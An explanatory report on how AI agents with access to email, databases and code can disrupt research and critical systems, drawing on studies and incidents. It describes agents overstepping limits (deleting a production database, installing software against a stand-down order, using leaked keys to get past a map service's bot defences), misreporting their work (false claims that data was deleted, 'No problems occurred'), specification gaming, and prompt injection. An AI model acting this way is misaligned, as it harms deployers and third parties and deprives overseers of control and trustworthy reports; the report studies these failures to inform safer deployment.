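# How unexpected behaviour by AI agents could disrupt research infrastructure and critical systems

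## AI agents, their access and the systems at stake

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as email, databases or a command line (a window for typing instructions to a computer). The model is usually a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most of the best-known agents appeared or gained their main abilities in 2024 and 2025. People use them to write software, fill in web forms, answer customers and keep records up to date. An agent with such access can do damage even when nobody attacks or misuses it. It may misread an instruction, or follow it in a way its owner never wanted, inside a system that many other people rely on. Universities, hospitals and water companies all have such systems.

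*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) identifies two differences between agents and older software. Unlike a chatbot, which interacts only with its user, an agent acts directly on the outside world, for instance on a flight-booking website. An agent can also work from a vague request, whereas a conventional program does exactly what its code specifies. This is much of the appeal of agents, but it also means that the person making the request hasn't spelled out the steps and can't be sure in advance which ones the agent will take.

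### How an agent works

Imagine a university librarian who asks an agent to find every record in the university's online archive that lacks a copyright licence, and to write to the authors. The agent works through a loop:

1. The librarian types the goal. Ordinary software around the model, known as scaffolding, combines the request with a list of the tools on offer and passes all of it to the model as text.
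2. The model returns text of its own, which names a tool and how to use it: search the archive for records with an empty licence field.
3. The scaffolding runs that search. To get in, it presents a credential, meaning a password, key or token that proves to the archive that the agent may act.
4. The archive returns a list of records, and the scaffolding adds the list to the text so far.
5. The model receives the longer text and picks the next tool call, perhaps a search for the first author's email address. The loop repeats until the model produces a final answer, or until the scaffolding reaches a limit on time or cost.

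The model produces text and has no direct access to the archive. Other software turns the text into actions, so the scaffolding or the archive can block a request whatever the model outputs. Mistakes can also build up as the loop repeats. If the first search selects the wrong records, every later step uses the wrong list, and the emails go to the wrong people.

Some products pause before the third step and ask a person to approve the call. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents and found three command-line agents that ask before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands, and four browser agents that ask only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. In six business products, a new email or a change in a database can start the loop, which then runs without human involvement.

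### What permissions allow

A permission is what a system technically allows an agent to do, which may be more than the owner wants. The word can mean quite different things in different systems.

| Permission | Email account | Database | Programming environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Open messages and attachments | Look up records | View code, and any passwords that someone left in it |
| Write | Create drafts, labels and filing rules | Add or change records | Edit files |
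| Delete | Remove messages | Remove records or whole tables | Remove files or entire projects |
| Send | Send messages in the owner's name | Export records to another system | Publish code to a shared site |
| Execute | Run automatic rules, such as forwarding | Run stored programs that alter many records at once | Run commands and install software |

An agent with permission to execute any command on a computer can generally also read, change or delete whatever its user account can reach.

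Permissions also vary in scope. An agent may have access to one person's calendar or to everyone's, and organisations often grant the wider access. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from security agencies in five countries, gives the example of an email assistant with write access to any inbox. The opposite practice, called least privilege, is to give a user or program only the permissions needed for its current task.

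The best evidence on what agents can do comes from the tools people build for them. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, examines 177,436 tools collected from public servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. It sorts them into tools that only read data, tools that analyse it, and "action" tools that change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of tool use.

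Stein measured use by downloads and could not see whether anyone ran a tool after downloading it. The data also exclude tools that companies keep to themselves. These gaps probably do not explain a rise of that size, however. Much of the rise came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a whole web browser or computer, and the permissions these tools give are hard to list in a table. If a person has logged in to email, payroll and a laboratory database in the same browser, an agent that controls the browser could reach all three. Software work still accounts for most of the activity, with 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads.

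### Developers, deployers and third parties

At least three parties have a stake in what an agent does. The developer is the company that makes the model. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work, such as the university in the example above. A third party is anyone else the agent's actions affect, such as an author who receives one of the emails. That author has no contract with the AI company and may not know that software wrote the message. For 21 of the 30 agents they studied, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI.

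Developers' models often reach deployers through another company. HubSpot, for example, which sells marketing and sales software, lets businesses set up their own agents. OpenAI supplies the models, HubSpot provides the service, and each business sets the instructions and permissions. Staufer and colleagues point out that HubSpot can't foresee every way its customers will use the service, and that the customers can't inspect the model.

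Calling an agent "corporate-owned" can mean that a corporation owns the model, the service on which the agent runs, or the agent itself, in the sense that it set the task, granted the permissions and holds the credentials. With ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI owns the model and the service, but a user sets the task. If a hobbyist runs free agent software at home and pays for access to a company's model, no corporation owns the agent itself, although it stops working if the company cuts off access.

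These distinctions matter most when something goes wrong and someone must find the person who can stop the agent. AI agents are not legal entities, so they can't be held legally responsible themselves. Chan and colleagues compare them to cars, which licence plates and registries connect to drivers. Agents have no general equivalent. Many websites require a login, and an agent's actions there can by default be traced to the user's account, but the account may identify the user only by a pseudonym.

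### Research infrastructure and critical systems

Research infrastructure means the shared services that research depends on. It includes repositories of papers and data, preprint servers (websites where researchers post papers before peer review), libraries, registries of reusable code, computing clusters, and email. Much of it is open by design, so that anyone can search it and many people can submit to it. A preprint server may therefore have to deal with agents even if its staff have never used one.

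A critical system is one whose failure would endanger health, safety or basic supply. Governments use the related term "critical infrastructure", which in the European Union covers physical or virtual assets essential to vital functions of society, as Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, explain. An EU directive of 2022 lists eleven sectors:

- energy, drinking water and wastewater
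- transport, health, and the production, processing and distribution of food
- banking, finance and public administration
- digital infrastructure and space

This list does not include research as a separate sector. Some research systems, such as hospital databases that hold both patient records and trial data, still serve a listed sector. But most preprint servers and code registries could fail badly without directly endangering anyone's life or water supply, so their failures belong in a different class of harm.

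Critical services use both office computing and operational technology. Office computing covers email, billing, staff rotas and customer records. Operational technology consists of the computers that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and railway signals. The agents on general sale work mainly in office computing, where they update customer records, edit files and click through web pages. AI is also used in physical operations. Sharma and Pursiainen describe robots that crawl through water infrastructure, robots that make deliveries in hospitals, and automatic systems that balance loads on a power grid within milliseconds. Most of this is specialised machinery, very different from a language model with access to email.

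An agent that can reach only a water company's email can't open a valve, but it can disrupt the work of the people who do, for instance by deleting a maintenance request. Some services depend so heavily on office computing that an agent could disrupt them without access to their equipment. A hospital that loses its appointment list, for example, may have to turn patients away even though all its scanners work.

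### The AI Agent Index

How much do outsiders know about the safety of these products? The fullest attempt to find out is the AI Agent Index, which Staufer and colleagues, a team from Cambridge, MIT and other universities, published in February 2026. They began with 95 candidates and kept 30. Every agent had to:

- work with little human oversight
- pursue a complex goal through at least three tool calls of its own
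- have write access to a computer
- cope with vague instructions

The agent also had to show some sign of importance, such as heavy search traffic or a developer worth at least $1 billion. It had to be publicly available, usable without engineering skill, and general in purpose. The agents that met these criteria were 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for business tasks.

The team then looked for 45 pieces of information on each agent in public documents and gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only four companies sent substantive comments. The researchers found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, 13 agents operated at the highest levels of autonomy, and only four of those had any published safety evaluation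 of the agent itself.

These numbers measure what companies disclose. A company may test its agent thoroughly and publish nothing, and the researchers ran no tests of their own. But a hospital or university that wants to buy an agent has much the same information as the researchers, unless it can get the results privately. Published tests of the underlying model don't fill the gap, because a model that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous with write access to a database. Leon Staufer, the lead author, told Free Malaysia Today that behaviour critical to safety also comes from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies.

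The Index also leaves out agents that companies build for internal use and agents designed for a single field, so a tool made only for laboratories or hospital wards would not qualify. It describes agents as they were on 31 December 2025, and both the products and the models inside them have changed since. The AI Agent Index website still showed that edition, with the same 30 agents, in August 2026.

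### How widely organisations use agents

Nobody seems to have a good count of the AI agents used in research bodies or essential services. Most official surveys measure AI use in general, so they count a firm that polishes its letters with a chatbot the same as a firm whose agent edits the customer database.

Researchers are heavy users of AI in this broad sense. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists for *AI in Science*, and nearly half reported using AI every day. This result should be treated with some caution because Google, which sells AI, produced the study with MIT's FutureTech group. Rules lag behind use, at least in Russia, where HSE University surveyed the heads and deputy heads of 424 universities and research institutes in May and June 2026. CNews (2026) reports in *Поддержка применения ИИ в организациях сферы науки* that 65% of the institutions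 gave staff practical support for using AI, such as training, but only 14% had adopted internal rules on it, and only 35 of the 424 had rules that covered research itself.

The best data on AI use in critical services comes from hospitals. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, used answers from 2,203 US hospitals to estimate that 81% used AI in 2025. They estimate that the share using generative AI, the kind that produces text, rose from 32% in 2024 to 77% in 2025. In 61% of hospitals, generative AI was part of the electronic patient record system. The survey figures do not show whether it could act on its own, but an agent would need the same connection to the record system.

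The evidence on AI agents in hospitals is limited and a year old. KLAS Research, a commercial firm, interviewed health organisations in 2025 and found only one using agentic AI (reported in Pennic, 2025, *Why Hospitals Are Choosing Efficiency Over 'Agentic' AI Hype in 2025*). Better figures should follow, because the American Hospital Association (2026) now asks hospitals whether they use AI that completes tasks autonomously, such as a scheduling agent.

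Food and transport firms appear to use less AI than most. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports a rate of about 14% in retail, against 19.8% for all businesses. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) finds that even firms that have adopted AI are least likely to use it in distribution, production and sourcing. The pattern looks similar in Britain, where 15.7% of wholesale and retail businesses and a smaller share of transport and logistics firms used AI in June 2026, according to *Wholesale and retail businesses slower to adopt AI than other sectors*, a summary of official statistics by the trade body IADS. No official survey appears to count agents separately in food, transport or water.

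The UK government's science and technology department (DSIT) asked 3,500 businesses about AI, including agents, between February and May 2025 for its *AI Adoption Research*. Technopolis Group, a consultancy that helped run the survey, reports that 16% of the businesses used AI and that agents were the least common type. A few months later, the consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,993 companies, and 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. Experimenting may involve little actual use, and Staufer and colleagues, who cite the figure, warn that such estimates are prone to hype and conflicts of interest. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies have since stated that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure, but they give no numbers.

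Gaps like this are common even in surveys about AI as a whole. An analyst at the Federal Reserve (2026) compared two US survey estimates of AI use from late 2025, one of 18% and the other of 78%. The first counts every firm equally, while the second gives more weight to firms with more employees and so comes closer to the share of people who work somewhere that uses AI. The second is probably more useful for judging exposure, because a failure at a large hospital group or supermarket chain affects far more people than one at a corner shop.

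Adoption can also be shallow. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found in June 2026 that about 35% of businesses with ten or more staff used AI, but only a tenth of those used it extensively. Over the same period, 55% of employees said they used AI for work or education. This is partly because large firms, which employ more people, are more likely to use AI. But the ONS also suggests that some employees use AI tools independently of their employers, so managers who answer these surveys may not know about all the AI used in their organisations.

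## What counts as unexpected behaviour

An AI agent's behaviour is unexpected if its deployer did not authorise it, or if it fell within the agent's instructions but turned out in a way the deployer could not reasonably have foreseen. Behaviour that an attacker caused or a user wanted does not count.

The university librarian's agent, for example, is asked to find archive records without a copyright licence and email the authors. If the agent deletes those records, it has gone beyond the request, even though the archive's permissions let it delete them. If it sends one email per record, so that a professor with 200 old papers receives 200 emails, it has done what the librarian asked, but the result is arguably still unexpected. The definition covers only what the agent does, regardless of whether the agent has intentions or is conscious, and whether the action causes harm.

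Other problems in the same archive could look much the same to an author who receives a strange email, but they have different causes and need different remedies.

| Cause | What it might look like in the archive |
|---|---|
| Software bug | The archive's search function has a coding fault and returns records that do have a licence |
| Operator error | The librarian types the name of the wrong collection, and the agent writes to the authors in it |
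| Deliberate misuse | A member of staff tells the agent to send the authors fake invoices |
| Prompt injection | An outsider hides text in a record that tells any agent reading it to forward the authors' addresses |
| Unexpected behaviour | The email system limits how many messages an account can send, and the agent opens new accounts to get round the limit |

### Where the borders blur

The line between an attack and unexpected behaviour is perhaps least clear for prompt injection. A model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stretch of text. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory study of six agents, argues that models therefore can't reliably tell the two apart. If that is right, an agent could mistake an innocent sentence on a web page, such as a reminder to delete old entries, for an instruction. The mechanism would be the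 same as in an attack, and the result would count as unexpected behaviour only because there was no attacker.

Operator error is also hard to separate from unexpected behaviour when the instruction is vague. Shapira and colleagues told one agent to check its email and respond when appropriate. It repeatedly replied to messages it had already answered, because nobody had told it when to stop. A human assistant wouldn't have needed to be told, which is a reason to count this as unexpected behaviour. But the researchers fixed it by revising the instruction over several days, much as programmers fix a bug.

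What a deployer can reasonably foresee also changes with time. An action that surprised deployers in 2024 may be a familiar risk by 2026. The definition therefore counts unauthorised actions whether or not anyone could have predicted them. Otherwise a behaviour would stop being "unexpected" once it became common, and an incident caused by a deployer ignoring a well-known risk would look like an ordinary accident.

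### Five kinds

Unexpected behaviour comes in at least five kinds, and a single incident can involve several of them.

The simplest kind of unexpected behaviour is when an agent acts on an assumption it hasn't checked. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a lawyer who asks an AI assistant to circulate a legal brief for feedback. Only the in-house team should see the brief, but the assistant sends it more widely, which breaches the client's privacy. The assistant could have asked first, but an agent that asks about everything saves its user very little work.

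In specification gaming, an agent meets the letter of a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Gabriel and colleagues retell a well-known example in which an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to crash repeatedly into objects that gave points, because this scored more than finishing the race. A later AI research assistant, given a strict time limit for its task, tried to rewrite the code to remove the limit.

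An agent may also persist after a refusal or an obstacle. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which an agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 created fake online identities and used them to press a maintainer of a real open-source project to approve malicious code. When challenged, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

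Sometimes an agent takes orders from someone who has no authority to give them. Two of the agents that Shapira and colleagues studied ran commands and moved files for a researcher who was not their owner. They carried out most of her requests that didn't look harmful, even those with no clear purpose. An impostor who exploits this weakness is carrying out an attack, but a colleague who wrongly assumes that the agent works for the whole department could trigger the same behaviour by accident.

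Finally, some failures occur only when agents interact. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, that used a wiki as a message board to trade answers on a timed test. Testing the agents one at a time would not have revealed this behaviour.

### The Agents of Chaos study

The most detailed collection of such failures comes from the February 2026 laboratory study by Shapira and colleagues. The team ran six agents on OpenClaw, free software that connects a model to messaging services, stored memory and other tools. Four agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The other two, Doug and Mira, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

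Each agent had its own virtual computer, which ran around the clock, and could use email and the chat service Discord. It could run any command on its computer, in some cases with administrator rights, and edit any file in its workspace, including the files that held its own instructions. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail. Every agent had an owner with authority over it, but most of the tests involved people who had no authority over the agent.

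The paper presents eleven main case studies:

| Case | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1. Disproportionate response | An agent wiped its own email set-up to protect a stranger's secret |
| 2. Obeying non-owners | Agents ran commands for people without authority, and one handed over a list of 124 emails |
| 3. Sensitive information | An agent withheld a social security number when asked for it directly, then disclosed it by sharing the whole email |
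| 4. Looping | Two agents exchanged messages for at least nine days |
| 5. Denial of service | About ten emails with large attachments overwhelmed the owner's email server |
| 6. Provider values | Moonshot's service cut off answers on politically sensitive topics with an "unknown error" |
| 7. Agent harm | A researcher used guilt to make an agent delete memories and agree to leave the chat server |
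| 8. Owner impersonation | A researcher took the owner's display name, and the agent deleted its own files on request |
| 9. Collaboration | Two agents worked out together how to download research papers |
| 10. Corruption | A researcher controlled an agent through a rulebook that outsiders could edit |
| 11. Libel | An agent emailed a false accusation to its contacts on an impostor's orders |

Few of these cases fit the definition of unexpected behaviour neatly. The collaboration case is mostly a success, and the "unknown error" came from the company hosting the model. Most of the others began with someone trying to cause trouble, but they are still relevant because many of the requests were ordinary ones that an innocent person could have made.

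In the email case, for example, a researcher called Natalie emailed Ash, her colleague Chris's agent, and asked it to keep a made-up password secret. Ash agreed, but then revealed on a public Discord channel that the secret existed. Natalie asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool installed for deleting emails, so it suggested partial solutions, and when she kept pushing, it offered to reset the whole email account as a "nuclear" option. She approved, and approved again when Ash asked her to confirm. The reset wiped the email set-up on Ash's computer, and Chris had to reinstall it by hand. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but Chris found the message still in the mailbox on the email provider's website, because the reset had affected only the local software.

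The reset is close to the border between unexpected behaviour and misuse, because Natalie approved it but Chris never authorised it. It was also avoidable, since asking Natalie to change the password would have solved the problem without deleting anything. The false report is a clearer case of unexpected behaviour, since nobody asked for it or wanted it. It may also be more serious, because Chris would soon have noticed that his agent's email had stopped working, but anyone who trusted the report would have believed that the password was safe.

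Ash made a similar false report in the case about guilt. It had published an account of its first week that named six researchers without their consent. One of them, Alex, complained and said each remedy Ash offered was inadequate. Ash removed the names from its memory files and said the record was gone, but the names were still in the running text of the conversation, which the scaffolding passes to the model at every step. Another researcher noticed the contradiction. Ash also declared more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then answered the next person who wrote to it. It had no way to mute incoming messages, so it could not have kept this promise even with a better model.

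The looping case shows how a small request can leave programs running indefinitely. A researcher asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and to monitor whether the file went out of date. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and announced that it had finished the set-up. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that would be hard to shut down, but it left the two programs running. In another test, the researcher told Ash and Flux to respond to each other's messages. Their nine-day exchange used about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), roughly the length of a short novel. That is cheap, but the same pattern could cost far more with larger files or a paid service.

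### What a study without failure rates can show

Shapira and colleagues argue that a single example under realistic conditions is enough to prove that a weakness exists, as in the tests companies commission to find holes in their computer security. Their argument is sound, though they did not try to estimate how often agents fail. An organisation that planned to rely on its agent's own reports of completed work, for example, now has good reason to check them.

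The study can't show which model is safer or how much risk an ordinary deployment carries. The researchers gave different agents different tests, and Ash, which features in most of the worst cases, also received much of their attention. They also did not document every failed attempt. Several people failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one succeeded in a new private chat, because Ash had no access there to its earlier suspicions. The paper also describes five tests in which the agents did not do what the researchers tried to make them do, such as forge an email sender's address.

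The set-up probably also made failures more likely. A later web version of *Agents of Chaos* acknowledges that the team did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, which warn against letting untrusted people message an agent directly. An organisation that follows them should see fewer of these failures, though this study cannot show how many fewer. Some of the causes are also easy to fix, such as the missing tool for deleting emails. But Shapira and colleagues doubt that better engineering around the model will remove the difficulty of separating instructions from other text.

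Scientific American reports that agents in AISI's test took 19 actions outside the intended scope, in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). The test included seven models, but Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. This rate is a poor guide to everyday use because AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' cybersafety filters and had misconfigured some of the prompts. But the misconfigured prompts can't explain every case, because in some runs the agents exceeded their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended.

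### The agents on Tencent's cloud

The definition is harder to apply to the next case, because it happened on the open internet and began with a harmless question. Between 28 September and 8 October 2026, agents running on servers of the Chinese technology company Tencent tried more than 2,600 times to get information from Amap, a map service owned by its rival Alibaba. A typical task was to find out which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most Amap users choose. The Swarmchasers, a loose group of researchers who met at a hackathon, discovered the activity, and TechRadar's *Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior* describes their findings in detail.

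Amap tries to keep out automated visitors. It expects a normal web browser and sometimes sets a puzzle to check that the visitor is human. The agents' software could send only simple requests, so Amap blocked them, and they tried other routes:

- They packed code into web addresses and submitted these to a public security scanner, so that the scanner's browser would run the code for them.
- They tried to forge the tokens that Amap uses to recognise genuine browsers.
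- They sent 57 requests to four servers that Alibaba uses for testing before release.
- In seven recorded cases, they used Amap access keys that they had found on the open web.

Most of these attempts failed. The forged tokens don't appear to have worked, and there is no evidence that the test servers replied. But requests made with one key, which another company had exposed in its public source code, returned real data, and the researchers could not tell whose account paid for them. Some information also came back through services that store copies of web pages.

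Tencent was the deployer, since it was using the agents to evaluate models that other companies had developed. It called the browsing unintended and, according to The Indian Express' *China's Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour*, found no evidence of deliberate targeting or coordination. If that is accurate, the case meets the definition, because nobody had authorised the agents to probe Alibaba's servers or use a stranger's key, and no attacker or user seems to have wanted them to. The behaviour was mainly persistence after an obstacle. Each agent worked separately, so it was not a failure between agents.

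Tencent could probably have predicted that some agents would look for a way round Amap's defences, though it might not have predicted the trick with the security scanner. TechRadar points out that if a test asks for data that only Amap displays, and the agents have no legitimate way through its defences, getting round them is almost the only way to reach a correct answer. It was also already public knowledge that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. This case therefore also involves a good deal of operator error.

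The messages that agents sent to the researchers' help inbox don't fit the definition, because the agents were responding to text that outsiders had planted. This was a friendly form of prompt injection. The researchers had noticed the agents using the word "fleet", a term from the group's own preliminary report, and guessed that they had read it. The group then added invisible text to the report, inviting agents to write to the inbox for help. TechRadar's *Thanks again for your help!* reports that the text included false claims about what this service had already done for other agents.

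What the agents said about themselves is weak evidence of what they were. Infobae's *Agentes de IA chinos se unieron al grupo de agentes de IA* (2026), a New York Times report in Spanish, quotes one agent that said it was Anthropic's Claude, working alone on a factual question for a user. The researchers think it probably was not Claude, and that Tencent had given the agents instructions from Anthropic's coding software, which include the name Claude. However, the agents' accounts of the websites they had tried matched the researchers' records.

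### The argument over "rogue"

The Swarmchasers call these agents "rogue", meaning that they act outside their intended scope or complete a task in an unintended way. Rowan Howard-Jones, one of the researchers, told a columnist in Mint that, for example, if she asks an agent for her bank balance but forgets to provide her login details, it shouldn't hack into the bank. The Tencent agents did something similar on a much smaller scale.

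Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes the best argument for using a strong word, though he does not defend this particular one. He told Scientific American that agents from several developers have repeatedly chosen methods their operators had not authorised, even though the companies have enormous financial incentives to prevent this. If he is right, calling each case a mistake in one company's test would overlook a pattern across developers.

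Critics object that the word shifts blame from people to software. In the same article, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says of agents in hacking tests: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." *There are no "rogue" AI agents* (Higgins, 2026) makes a related complaint about OpenAI, whose agents acted in ways the company had neither expected nor, apparently, restricted. *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (Olson, 2026) argues that human-like descriptions of agents distract from inadequate safeguards and from the failures of the people responsible for them.

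Mitchell's argument is persuasive for tests that ask for hacking, but nobody asked the Tencent agents to hack anything. Higgins's complaint applies better. Tencent promised afterwards to tighten its network controls, which suggests it had left its agents with more internet access than they needed. Still, the agents kept trying to get past Amap's defences, which were a restriction even though Tencent had not set them.

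The bigger problem with "rogue" is that it suggests an agent has abandoned its task for a purpose of its own. These agents instead stuck to a trivial question long after a sensible person would have given up. The word fits the Swarmchasers' narrow definition, but most readers will never see that definition. Tencent's preferred word, "unintended", is more accurate but has a similar weakness, because it leaves out who designed the test. It is clearer to say that Tencent gave its agents a question they could hardly answer by permitted means, and that they then tried other means, to the detriment of companies that had no part in the test.

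## How access to email, databases and code turns an error into damage

The agents on Tencent's cloud did little harm, mainly because Amap's defences stopped most of what they tried. An agent working inside its deployer's own systems often faces no such defences, and the damage then depends more on the system than on the error.

*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026), a paper on coding agents, describes three developers on one team who had switched off the prompts asking them to approve each command, because the prompts slowed them down. Their computers also held credentials for the organisation's live production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents deleted tables from those databases. Both were temporary tables that the developers had recently made and intended to rebuild, so the organisation lost nothing and did not treat the deletions as security incidents. On another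 task, the same agents could have deleted an important table, and nothing would have stopped them.

An error is most likely to end in a serious loss when five conditions hold at once:

1. The agent has permission to take the harmful action, whether or not its owner knows this.
2. Nobody has to confirm the action.
3. The action finishes before anyone can stop it.
4. The system has no way to undo it.
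5. The backups lie within the agent's reach, so it can destroy them too.

Breaking the chain at any one of these points can prevent the loss or make it much smaller.

### Why confirmation and recovery fail

To prevent damage, many coding agents can ask a person to confirm each action, but people get used to clicking "approve". Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands they approve are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

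In a more worrying experiment described in the same article, a research company paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and replaced one of the prompts they saw with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The share who refused was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these results to support an automatic check it was introducing. The testers also had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects, and people may be more careful with their own files. Still, a quarter of real interactive sessions start with the prompts turned off, so even a careful user would not be asked before a dangerous command ran.

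The damage is often hard to repair. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing files. ("YOLO mode" is slang for letting an agent run without approvals.) Among cases where it was clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved total or partial permanent loss, and another 29% took substantial effort to fix. These percentages are probably too high for agent errors in general, because people are more likely to report a disaster than a mistake they fixed quickly. The reports also include some attacks.

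Agents also often fail to report their errors. In 68% of the reports that describe the agent's reaction, it continued as if nothing had gone wrong. One agent wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

### The University of Cincinnati laboratory

An incident at the University of Cincinnati's Digital Epidemiology Laboratory shows several steps in this chain in a research setting. Cuadros and Maiga (2026) reconstruct it from system logs in *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent*. The laboratory used six agents in its daily work. The main one, Helix, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and could run commands on the laboratory's computer without any check. Another, Atlas, used Claude Opus 4.6 and reviewed the other agents' work. Helix had instructions to ask first when uncertain, but also to "be resourceful before asking". No rule covered installing software.

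The trouble began with a tool that connects agents to Google's email, calendar and document services. The laboratory's principal investigator (PI) asked both agents to evaluate it. Helix recommended installing it immediately. Atlas objected that nobody had examined its security and that the laboratory had no clear need for it, and the PI agreed to wait. Atlas then told Helix to stand down, and Helix acknowledged the message.

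Six hours later, the PI forwarded Helix a social media thread about the same tool, for discussion. The thread was enthusiastic and included installation commands, but it was meant for human developers. The PI then asked whether Helix had any insights from the day. Helix replied that the laboratory's systems were brittle, a fair comment after several faults that day, and that the tool was the solution. The PI answered "continué", a habitual way of saying "keep talking". Helix answered in Spanish that it would install the tool "with your approval", and ran the first command without waiting for a reply.

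| Minutes after the thread arrived | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Helix tries to install the tool's components | A prompt asks for confirmation, and the attempt ends |
| 4 | Helix repeats the command with an option that skips the prompt | 107 components arrive and overwrite the registry that listed the laboratory's own 17 |
| 6 | Helix tries to set up a login | The attempt fails because a program is missing |
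| 7 | Helix installs that program for the whole computer | The installation succeeds |
| 9 | Helix tries the login again | The attempt fails because it needs more Google software |
| 10 | Helix tries to install that software as an administrator | The computer refuses |
| 12 | The PI asks what Helix is installing, then writes "Stop" | Helix stops |

The next day, Helix told Atlas that the installation had failed because some software was missing, but did not say that it had been unauthorised. During a routine review, Atlas found and removed the program from the seventh minute but missed the 107 components and the overwritten registry. Those were found only in a full review three days after the incident. Staff could rebuild the registry because the laboratory's original 17 components were still on the disk.

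The documented harm was therefore small, and Cuadros and Maiga report no loss of research data. The near miss was more serious. Helix did not yet have access to the laboratory's email, calendar or cloud services through the tool, but if the computer had accepted the administrator command, Helix would probably have gone on to set up credentials for them. An agent's permissions can therefore grow during a task, and a list of what it can access may be out of date within hours.

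Cuadros and Maiga call the failure a "directive weighting error". Helix had a specific order not to install the tool and a general instruction to be resourceful. They say the thread made the general instruction more prominent, and it outweighed the specific order. Helix gave much the same explanation when the PI questioned it afterwards, but its first report had been quite different. The researchers treat the later explanation as text the model generated in answer to questions, which may not reflect what happened inside it.

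The term describes which instruction prevailed better than it explains why. Helix had already recommended the tool before it received the thread, so the thread may have made little difference. Models also sometimes fail to follow conflicting instructions regardless of what else they have read. Cuadros and Maiga accept that a single case can't separate these possibilities from the effects of a permissive set-up. That would require repeating the situation with and without the thread. The case also can't show how often such failures occur, because the logs cover only about two earlier weeks of comparable operation. Cuadros, who built and ran the system, took part in the incident he analysed.

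Whichever explanation is right, the only barrier that held was the restriction on administrator commands, which was part of the computer's permissions. The order to stand down was only a message, and Helix acted against it. The confirmation prompt came with an option to skip it.

### PocketOS

PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms, had no such restriction in the right place. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database in nine seconds. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, describes how the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a credential mismatch while working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing. The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

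The agent needed a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also be used to delete live data. The agent sent a single request, and Railway's system deleted the volume that held the production database.

A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it. The agent used the API, the channel through which programs send requests, where deletions took effect at once. The volume also held PocketOS's backups. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* reports that when Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. The agent's explanation deserves the same caution as Helix's account, although it fits the sequence of events.

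The error also harmed people who had no connection with the agent. The next morning, a Saturday, drivers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct the missing records from payment records, calendars and emails.

On 27 April, he announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains on the company's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway also changed its API so that every deletion made through it can now be undone for 48 hours.

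Crane wrote that every Railway token had unlimited powers. Railway's Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but that the process for creating one did not make the right choice obvious. Even by Railway's account, the product's design led a customer towards far more access than the job needed.

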